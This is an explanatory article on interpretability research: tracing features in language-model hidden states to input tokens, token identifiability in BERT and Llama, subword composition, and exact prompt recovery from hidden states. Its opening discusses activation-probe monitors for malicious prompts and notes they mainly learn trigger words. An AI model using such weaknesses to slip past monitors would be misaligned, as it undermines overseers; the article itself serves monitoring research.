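# Tracing Features in a Neural Network's Representations Back to Input Tokens

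## Internal features, input tokens and three questions about their relation

Tracing a feature back to input tokens is a task in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. A language model turns a text into many vectors (lists of numbers), and researchers can read some properties of the text from them, such as whether a film review is favourable or a request is malicious. Finding which words led to such a reading is a separate and usually harder problem.

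The problem matters in practice for monitoring deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that run on the internal vectors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. A score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure. These classifiers add very little computation because the model computes the vectors anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends such classifiers as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations on for slower analysis that requires more computation.

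Some production monitors pool their readings over the whole prompt, while others take one reading at the end. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's text, and read the score at the last token of that instruction. On three open models, this improved the detection of unfamiliar kinds of attack by up to about 4 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a score ranks malicious inputs above harmless ones. But the score is now read at a token the user didn't write, and a reviewer who receives the alarm has only a single number and a prompt of perhaps several thousand words, with nothing to show which words led to the score.

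The reviewer has good reason to want to know which tokens set off the alarm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers of this type mainly learn trigger words and typical instruction phrasing, and Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble ordinary requests from people who defend computer systems. The reviewer should respond differently to an alarm caused by the word "exploit" in a bug report than to one caused by a request for working attack code.

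### From tokens to hidden states

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical tokenizer splits the sentence "The film was not good." into six tokens: the five words and the full stop. Each token has a position, here 1 to 6, and the model keeps one vector per position throughout its computation. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token during training.

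The model then passes the vectors through its layers, often several dozen. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, each layer makes two additions to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

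Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer can only add to the vector, although an addition may cancel something already there.

The attention term is itself a sum, over components called attention heads. One head contributes to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W h_j^{l-1}$$

where $W$ is a matrix that training has fixed for this head, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over all $j$. The head computes the weights afresh for every text, from how well the vector at position $i$ matches the vector at position $j$. The restriction $j \le i$ holds for models of the GPT type, which look only backwards. In our sentence the hidden state at "not" therefore cannot depend on "good", which comes later. BERT, an older model that Google built for analysing text and not for generating it, has no such restriction.

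The other addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attention weights are held fixed, and apart from a rescaling step that the formulas above omit, the MLP is the only part of a layer that combines information non-linearly. This matters for a word like "not", whose effect depends on what it negates.

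### Features, gradients and ablations

A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a property read from a hidden state as one number. The simplest way to read one is to choose a direction $w$, a vector of the same length as the hidden state, and take the dot product:

$$f = w \cdot h$$

A classifier that works this way is called a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, record the hidden states, and fit $w$ so that $f$ separates the two groups. Different fitting methods give somewhat different directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tried five methods for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The cosine similarity between any two of the directions ranged from about 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction. The directions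 are clearly related but give different readings, so an explanation of one reading may not apply to another.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply features without labelled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Each entry has a unit that measures how strongly it is present:

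$$f = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$$

The unit stays at zero unless its input exceeds the threshold $b$, in which case researchers say that the feature fires. The rewriting is never perfect, so the dictionary does not capture part of each hidden state.

Either kind of reading shows that information is present at some position, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe is no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with toxic quotations inside neutral reports. When they removed the internal components of Gemma-2-2B that fed only a toxicity probe, the probe's score fell from about 103 to 41, but the model's next word never changed. When they removed the components that fed only the next word, that word changed every time and the score hardly moved. The separation was less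 clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own components also changed a quarter of the next words. A method that explains the model's output may therefore explain nothing about the feature, which is what the reviewer with the alarm needs explained.

The gradient is one of two tools used in nearly all attempts to connect features with words. It measures how fast $f$ would change if the embedding of one token changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens, so they take little compute. Gradients describe only very small changes, and as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write in *Toward Transparent AI*, an explanation built on them is only as valid as this local linear approximation.

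In an ablation, a cruder method, the researcher removes or replaces a token or an internal component, runs the model again and compares the values of $f$. This tests a real change, but each change requires another run, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Deleting "good" from the example leaves "The film was not.", which reads as an incomplete sentence.

### Why a verdict can fire on a full stop

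Suppose a researcher has found a feature for negative verdicts, and it fires on "The film was not good." at position 6, the full stop. The full stop did not cause the activation in any interesting sense, because the vector there before the first layer is the embedding of a full stop, which is much the same in a rave review as in a bad one. The MLP takes input from only one position, so any information about the film in the hidden state at position 6 must have come through attention heads from positions 1 to 5.

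Tigges and colleagues found that real models routinely store information about a phrase at the punctuation after it. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model, short stories with phrases such as "John hates parties," and measured how strongly its guess about John's mood depended on the phrase and on the comma after it. With the attention patterns frozen, they replaced the information at the words before the comma with that from the opposite phrase, and the model's preference for the right answer weakened by 38%. Replacing only the information at the commas weakened it by 37%. The effect grew with distance, and in a variant with full stops and 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stops mattered 1.15 times as much as the phrases. This may make it harder for a reviewer to trace a feature to its source in a long prompt.

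These are small models by present standards, and later work suggests that reliance on punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that in the later layers of GPT-2, performance on a question-answering task stayed high when only the vectors at full stops and question marks were kept, and collapsed when those vectors were removed. In Gemma, the punctuation vectors were sufficient at three layers, but they were not both sufficient and necessary at any layer. It is therefore worth checking how much information a full stop carries in each model.

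Whether a feature fires at the token that caused it also depends on the feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features that mark the full stop at the end of a sentence. These features nearly always fire at the token that caused them. A punctuation feature and a verdict feature can both be active in the same vector at position 6, and the one caused by a token elsewhere cannot be identified from the position alone.

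Tracing is also difficult because the information may change before or after it moves. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues followed the sentiment reading at negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", through the layers. The reading changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction. They suspect that MLPs cause much of this change but did not establish it. The reading at "good" in the example would similarly have to start positive, turn negative some layers later, and only then be copied to the full stop.

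A made-up miniature shows why such combinations cause trouble. Let $n$ be 1 if the text contains "not", $g$ be 1 if it contains "good", and $t$ be 1 if it contains "terrible", and otherwise let each be 0. Let the verdict feature be

$$f = \text{ReLU}(n + g - 1) + t$$

For "The film was not good." the feature's value is 1, and deleting either "not" or "good" lowers it to 0. Ablation therefore credits each word with the whole value, and the two credits add up to 2. Gradients fail in a different way. For "The film was long." the expression inside the ReLU is –1, so a slight change in $n$ or $g$ has no effect and both gradients are zero, although the two words together would switch the feature on.

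### Recovery, inversion and attribution

Much confusion about "what a feature responds to" comes from running together three questions.

*Which input can be recovered from this hidden state?* Here the researcher tries to compute the text that led to the whole vector $h$ at some position, without using the feature. The answer is a text or part of one, and it can be the exact prompt.

*Which inputs would produce this feature?* This question starts from the single number $f$, or only the direction $w$, and its answer is a collection of texts. Researchers search a large dataset for the examples with the highest values, or use an optimisation procedure to construct an input that raises the value. Räuker and colleagues point out that the search can find only what the dataset contains. In the miniature, the collection includes "The film was terrible." and "The soup was not good." as well as the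 original sentence.

*How much did each token contribute to the feature on this input?* Here the text and the feature are both given, and the answer is a score for each token. This is token-level attribution, which is what the reviewer needs. The scores may come from gradients, from ablations, or from tracing the contributions of individual attention heads. In every case, they explain the number the researcher chose to measure, which is not the same as explaining the model's own computation, as Popovič and Färber (2026) caution in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*.

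Research on image networks has long distinguished between the last two questions. *Feature Visualization* (2017) separated generating examples of what a network detects from identifying which part of a given example caused an activation. Recovering the input from a hidden state is a third task, and solving any one of the three does not solve the others.

Perfectly recovering the prompt from the hidden state at the last position is a striking result about how much that vector retains, but the reviewer already has the prompt. Recovery does not provide scores for the words or show which other texts would set off the alarm.

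Inverting the feature also fails the reviewer, for a different reason. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers and $f$ is only one number, so many hidden states share the same value of $f$, and we have no reason to expect the inputs that produce them to share many words. For example, "terrible" may well top the list for the negative-verdict feature, but it does not occur in "The film was not good." and so cannot have contributed to the feature there. The list is still a useful source of hypotheses if someone tests them on the prompt at hand.

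Attribution is local, meaning that a score applies only to the sentence it was computed for. The word "not" raised the verdict feature in this sentence, but it would probably lower it in "The film was not bad." A low score also does not mean that the hidden state has lost all information about a word. In the miniature, "film" contributes nothing to $f$, because replacing it with "soup" would leave the value at 1. The hidden state at the full stop may still hold a readable trace of "film" that the direction $w$ does not pick up.

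## How much of a word remains in its own hidden state

The hidden state at a position starts out as the embedding of one token, but in later layers it may hold information from the whole sentence. Attention runs between these hidden states, so someone who draws an arrow between "not" and "good" to show attention between the two words is assuming that each hidden state still represents its own word. A researcher who sees a feature fire at "good" and names "good" as its source makes the same assumption.

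*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested the assumption on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. BERT-Base is now a historical model, but the paper's two experiments still show why there is no single answer to how much of a word is left. Both experiments used the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which contains 408 pairs of English sentences, or 21,723 tokens.

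### Identifying a token from its hidden state

In the identity test, the researchers tried to pick out each input token using only the hidden state at its position. They ran all the texts through BERT and recorded the input vector $x_i$ of every token and its hidden state $h_i^l$ after every layer $l$. The input vector is the token's embedding plus two vectors that mark its position and the sentence it belongs to. For each layer, they then trained a map $g_l$ to estimate $x_i$ from $h_i^l$, using 70% of the texts for training, 15% for deciding when to stop, and 15% for the test. Finally, they applied the map to hidden states from the test texts and looked up the nearest input vector within the same text:

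$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_k \; d\big(g_l(h_i^l),\, x_k\big)$$

The test counts a token as identified if $\hat{k} = i$, meaning that the nearest vector is the token's own.

A linear map, which only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, identified 93% of tokens at the last layer when the distance $d$ depended on the angle between vectors, compared with about 1.7% for random guessing. Without any map, the hidden states stayed close to their input vectors up to layer 4, after which the identification rate fell steadily. The later layers therefore still contained most of the information about the token, but in a changed form. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, although a map trained on layer 12 worked well on all earlier layers.

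The 93% is less impressive given that the lookup chooses only among the tokens of one text, at most 92, rather than all the tokens BERT knows. The input vector also includes the token's position, so some of the map's success could come from recovering position. The map has to recover position when a word occurs in both sentences of a pair, as is common with paraphrases. Brunner and colleagues argue that position can't explain the whole result, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. This argument is indirect, and removing the position vectors from the target would have been a better test.

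Maps trained to recover neighbouring tokens from the same hidden state did much worse than those trained to recover its own token, and their success fell in deeper layers and for more distant neighbours. So BERT's hidden states are more closely related to their own tokens than to neighbouring ones.

### Hidden Token Attribution

The other experiment measured influence, using gradients of the whole hidden state and not of a single feature. The hidden state at position $i$ and the input vector of token $j$ are both vectors, so the derivative $\partial h_i^l / \partial x_j$ is a table of numbers, and its norm expresses the overall size of the table as one number that is never negative. Hidden Token Attribution divides this norm by the sum of the norms for all tokens in the text:

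$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_i^l / \partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_i^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

For example, if a text has three tokens with norms 4, 5 and 1, their contributions are 40%, 50% and 10%. The researchers were mainly interested in $c_{ii}^l$, a token's contribution to its own hidden state.

| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own hidden state | Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own state |
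|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, a token's own contribution to its hidden state is already below a third. Every token is still the largest contributor to its own hidden state in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributes more in about 30% of cases.

These percentages depend on the length of the text, since the contributions must add up to 100%. MRPC texts average 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token about 1.7%. A contribution of 10.7% is roughly six times that. In a second dataset, whose texts average 11 tokens, the tokens' own contributions were somewhat larger, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to the shorter texts.

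Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby words, though distant words contribute more in later layers. In one example, the hidden state at "fit" in "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy" drew on its neighbours at first, then in later layers on the object "strategy" and the second "fit" in the paraphrase. From about layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own contribution than articles, prepositions and pronouns did. We would therefore expect context to dominate the hidden state at the full stop from the film review, because a full stop has little meaning of its own.

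### Why a small contribution can leave a token readable

It may seem odd that a token contributes about a tenth of the influence on its hidden state and yet a simple map can identify it 93% of the time. The two numbers measure different things. Suppose a hidden state consists of only two numbers,

$$h = (u,\; 9v)$$

where $u$ identifies the token at this position and $v$ comes from its neighbour. A small change in $v$ moves the hidden state nine times as far as the same change in $u$, so Hidden Token Attribution gives 90% to the neighbour and 10% to the token. But a linear map that reads only the first number recovers $u$ exactly.

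A token can also have most of the influence on a hidden state without being recoverable from it. If the hidden state were the single number $9u + v$, the token, $u$, would have 90% of the influence. But if $u$ could be 0 or 1 and $v$ any whole number from 0 to 100, a hidden state of 9 could come from either $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ or $u = 0$ and $v = 9$, so no map could recover $u$ from it.

At BERT's last layer, about 30% of tokens are not the largest contributor to their own hidden state, but the linear map fails to identify only 7% of tokens. So at least 23% of tokens are identifiable even though another token contributed more to their hidden state.

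Hidden Token Attribution uses gradient norms, so it measures how sensitive a hidden state is to each input token. Brunner and colleagues present it as a measure of how much of a word its hidden state still contains, but a contribution of 10.7% does not mean that the word makes up 10.7% of the vector. The norm also has no sign, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers a feature. The researchers note that multiplying the gradient by the token's embedding would suit that purpose better.

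A more serious problem for tracing features is that the norm combines movement in all directions, while a feature measures only one. In the two-number example, a feature that measures the first number depends entirely on the token with the 10% contribution. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes, so a large norm does not establish that deleting or replacing the word would change the hidden state much.

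### Models that predict the next token

There is reason to doubt that BERT's 93% would carry over to today's chat models, which are GPT-type models. BERT learned by filling in tokens that its developers had hidden or replaced, so its last layer has to output the token that belongs at the same position. A GPT-type model has to output the next token, and the exact identity of the current token matters less for that.

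In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same text with next-token prediction and with BERT's task, to isolate the effect of the training task. They estimated how much information each hidden state carried about its input token. This information declined layer by layer with next-token prediction, while with BERT's task it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The estimates are rough because they cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sort the hidden states into 10,000 groups, but the contrast fits what each task requires.

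The recovery also makes the identity test harder to interpret. As Voita and colleagues point out, information that a hidden state loses and later regains has to come from other positions. A token in BERT's upper layers may therefore be identifiable partly because its neighbours make it predictable, rather than because its own embedding survived.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues studied two larger models that predict the next token, Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text to identify the token at a given position and the tokens up to three places before it. The probes chose from the model's whole vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2), so their accuracy is not comparable with the rates for BERT.

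On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of an ordinary word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, accuracy fell abruptly in the early layers. The researchers call this abrupt drop erasure.

The drop in probe accuracy doesn't seem to come from the probes having seen too few names in training. Sequences from names and from other text were about equally rare in the training data, and accuracy dropped much less for the first and middle tokens of the same names. The evidence for some special process at the end of a word is therefore fairly good, at least for these two models. "Erasure" may be too strong a term, since a failed linear probe shows only that this probe can't read the information.

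Erasure is also an unreliable sign of where words end. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a list of word-like units from Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. The figure for Llama-3-8b was only 5%, although the other sequences included some plausible set phrases.

### From pieces to a word

When a word spans several tokens, a representation of the whole word seems to replace those of its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama-2-7b normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the nearest embedding was the intact word's in more than 80% of cases. A search for "ts" in such a hidden state may well fail even though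 a search for "cats" would succeed.

Words split into several tokens required another test. The researchers inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64% of cases, but no layer worked for 22.6% of the words. The last token of a rare word may therefore not represent the whole word, or may do so in a form this test can't detect.

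Spelling and meaning can also be read from the same vector using different maps. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as "Athens – Greece + China = Beijing" on hidden states from Llama-2-7b. The nearest vector was correct in 47% of cases with the raw hidden states, and in 80% after a linear map built from the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. A map built from heads that copy literal tokens worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". An earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), identified these heads and found that token-copying heads attend to the next token, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word. A feature that depends on a word's meaning may therefore get that meaning from the word's last token, even when the earlier tokens distinguish the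 word from others.

### Following the first piece through the heads

Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model combines the pieces of a word, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They too split single-token words artificially, to compare the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word. In a layer near the end of Llama-2-7b, the hidden state for "po" + "or" has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with that of "poor", while "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error".

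The last piece is the same in both words, so any difference at its position must come from the first piece. The researchers tested 6,409 such pairs with activation patching, copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. They took the attention output at the last piece in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run and put it into the failed one. This moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other run's word, so that "err" + "or" came to resemble "poor". No other single component had a larger effect in these pairs.

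Three attention heads carried most of this signal. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%, well above the 24% those two results add up to. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed just 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings information from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the MLP layers retrieve the word from a kind of stored dictionary. Busigin and Pinter dispute that this is a discrete lookup, because the result improved smoothly, rather than at a threshold, as they scaled the MLP output from zero to its normal strength.

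Two controls make the finding more convincing. Attention also carries information between ordinary words, but the same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also made the model's top next-token prediction match its prediction for the intact word more often, raising the rate from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. The rate for successful splits was 60.4%.

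The same division of work appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers it took varied with how a model encodes positions. Most of the process was complete within one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, such as Llama, and within five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2.

All these experiments used words that the tokenizer would normally keep as a single token. It is not known whether the model processes words the same way when they always span several tokens, as many rare words, technical terms and names do. Someone reviewing suspicious prompts will see many such words.

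When Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces, the middle pieces passed on information from the first. Corrupting the hidden states at all the middle positions lowered the similarity to the intact word by up to 21% in five-piece words, although the tokens there had not changed. A head that reads from a middle piece may therefore be picking up information about the first, so when tracing a feature, it is safer to name the whole word as the source than the piece the head attended to.

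## Recovering the whole prompt from hidden states

Feucht and colleagues' probes could no longer find "Star" in the hidden state at the end of "Star Wars", but the information may have changed form rather than disappeared. For GPT-type models, there is a mathematical reason to think it is still there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts never lead to exactly the same hidden state at the last position. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position.

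### The injectivity theorem

The theorem is about the map from a prompt $s$ to $r(s;\theta)$, the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, meaning all the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a developer draws the starting parameters at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and then takes a finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained parameters $\theta_T$ satisfy

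$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a result "almost sure". Exceptions exist, but the chance of drawing one is zero, just as the chance that a random number between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.5 is zero.

This seems to conflict with how the layers work. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer, first subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). Additions to the residual stream can also cancel each other. Many of the model's components are therefore not injective as functions of arbitrary vectors.

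But prompts supply only a finite number of the possible vectors. Squaring isn't injective either, since 2 and –2 have the same square. Yet if we draw a thousand numbers at random from a continuous range, there is zero probability that two are exact opposites, so their squares will almost surely all be different. Similarly, a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has a finite number of possible prompts, and two of them produce the same hidden state only if the parameters happen to have exactly the values that make them match.

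### The proof in three steps

The first step is to show that $r$ is a real-analytic function of the parameters. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point, as polynomials and exponentials do. A transformer adds, multiplies, divides and nests such functions, which keeps the result real-analytic. Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no area in two dimensions or no volume in three. For example, $x^2 - y^2$ is zero on two lines in the plane, and lines have no area. ReLU lacks this property because it is zero for all negative inputs.

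Next, take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last hidden states:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic too, and it is zero exactly where the prompts collide. To show that collisions have measure zero, we only need to find one parameter setting, however unrealistic, at which the two states differ. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can set all attention and MLP weights to zero and choose different embeddings or position vectors for the last position of each prompt.

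"The film was good." and "The film was bad." are harder to separate because both end with the same token, the full stop at position 5. For such pairs, Nikolaou and colleagues construct an attention head that gives nearly all its weight to the first position where the prompts differ, here position 4, and copies information about that token to the last position. Parameters drawn at random from a distribution with a density then avoid a collision between these two prompts with probability one. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the draw avoids all collisions with probability one.

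The last step deals with training, which does not move the parameters at random and might in principle steer them into a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with

$$\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and $\eta$ is the step size. The danger is a step that squashes a whole region of parameters onto a set with no volume. With a single parameter, the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, for instance, every starting value lands exactly on 0.

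The determinant of the step's derivative matrix measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. In the one-parameter example, it is zero everywhere. For a transformer, it is a real-analytic function of the parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that it is positive when all parameters are zero and the step size is below 1, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. After one step, the parameters therefore still follow a distribution with a density. The argument can be repeated for any finite number of steps, whichever training examples they use.

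### Exact numbers and stored numbers

The proof requires real-analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU. This matters little for current models. The 18 well-known ones that Nikolaou and colleagues looked at, including Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all use smooth alternatives such as GELU or SiLU. One can also force a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

A bigger gap between theory and practice is that the proof treats parameters as exact real numbers. Computers store them with limited precision, so their possible values form a finite grid. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to the last position's state at every layer, but notes that no training step on such a grid strictly meets the proof's condition. Common practices such as clipping large gradients and training at low precision also fall outside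 the proof.

The theorem can't hold at every prompt length when hidden states are stored with finite precision. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it carries up to 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of these prompts must produce the same hidden state at the last position. "Lossless" is too strong for long prompts on real hardware, although nobody may ever come across such a collision, because nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings of tokens.

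### Searching for collisions

The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the states are. Two states that differ only in the tenth decimal place are different in theory but may be indistinguishable in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last hidden states of all pairs, about 5 billion. They found no collisions in any model or layer.

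The closest two prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. These distances also grew with depth in the other models. However, the hidden states grow longer with depth too, and von Strauss found that the distances stay roughly constant relative to that length, so the growth doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

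Randomly sampled prompts are an easy test because most of them have little in common. For a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest last states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They counted more than 343 billion pairs per model and found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. In two larger models, the closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in a few line breaks at the end.

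In another test, more relevant to tracing features, they added the same ending to 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia: "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is always "dog", so the passage makes no difference to the prediction. Yet the hidden states at the last position differed for every pair of passages, by at least 6.2 at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A hidden state can therefore retain traces of text that doesn't affect the model's next prediction.

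### SIPIT with a vocabulary of three tokens

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT ("Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates"), requires the model and the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It works because in GPT-type models, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. If we know the earlier tokens, we can try each token in the vocabulary at the next position and see which one reproduces the observed state.

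Suppose the vocabulary consists of "not", "good" and "bad", each hidden state has two numbers, and the unknown prompt is "not good". The table gives made-up values for the observed states and the states the model computes for each candidate.

| Position | Observed state | With "not" | With "good" | With "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.1) | (–0.7, 0.3) |
| 2, after "not" | (0.5, –0.4) | (0.1, 1.1) | (0.5, –0.4) | (–0.3, 0.6) |

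At position 1, only "not" reproduces the observed state, so it must be the first token. The algorithm then runs the model on "not not", "not good" and "not bad", and only "not good" reproduces the observed state at position 2. The theorem guarantees that no other candidate matches.

Recovering the prompt one position at a time takes at most one attempt per vocabulary token at each position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the maximum is about a million attempts, whereas the number of possible prompts has 95 digits. Recovery still works with inexact observed states if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

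Making a million attempts would still be slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It feeds the model a freely adjustable vector in place of the next token's embedding, and uses the gradient to move this vector so that the resulting hidden state gets closer to the observed one. It then tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. If that token fails, it adjusts the vector again. The gradients affect only the order of the attempts, so a poor guess slows the search but does not lead to a wrong answer.

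Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random sequences of tokens. It recovered every token of every prompt in a mean time of 28 seconds, compared with about 3,890 seconds for a brute-force version that tried tokens in random order. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method, recovered none, but its developers designed it to find prompts that work well, not to reconstruct a particular text, so this comparison isn't very informative.

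SIPIT also recovered all 50 of the 10-token test prompts in each of two larger models, in about 112 seconds for Mistral-7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. In both, it had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position. Much of the difference in time comes from Llama's vocabulary, which is four times larger than Mistral's.

### Recovery from the last state alone

According to the theorem, the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but the SIPIT algorithm needs the hidden states at every position to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues write that recovering the prompt efficiently from the last state alone is not straightforward, and leave it to future work.

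The states at the earlier positions let SIPIT check each token before moving to the next. With just the last state, an algorithm can only check complete prompts, and it can't be sure when part of a guess is right. Other researchers have trained separate networks to reconstruct text from a single embedding or from a model's output probabilities, but these reconstructions are approximate and aren't guaranteed to match the original.

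This limits what we can conclude from SIPIT's success about any single hidden state. At the end of "Star Wars", SIPIT has already recovered "Star" from an earlier position and has to find only the last token. Its success therefore doesn't show that "Star" can be read from the hidden state at the end of the name. The theorem implies that this state contains a trace of "Star", setting aside limited numerical precision, but the trace may be tiny or in a form that no practical method can read. Similarly, the hidden state at the full stop after a film review in principle identifies the whole review, but there may be no practical way to read the review from that state alone.

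### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Developers often store models at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and again found no collisions. In the three models for which they give a comparison, the smallest distance between last states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. The recovery tests above used 4-bit weights for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so rounding did not prevent exact recovery either.

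In contrast, von Strauss ran models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families at their normal precision, on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, and then rounded each number in the last position's hidden state. There were no collisions before rounding or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per number, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

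The two results are consistent. A model with rounded weights is a model with slightly different parameters, and its hidden states can still take a very large number of values. Rounding the states themselves can make different vectors identical, and no algorithm can tell those vectors apart afterwards.

It is possible to calculate when rounding the states is safe. If the possible values are $\delta$ apart, rounding moves each number by at most $\delta/2$, and so moves a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states stay distinct if each moves by less than half the distance between them. If $m$ is the smallest distance between any two states in the set, no collision can occur as long as

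$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

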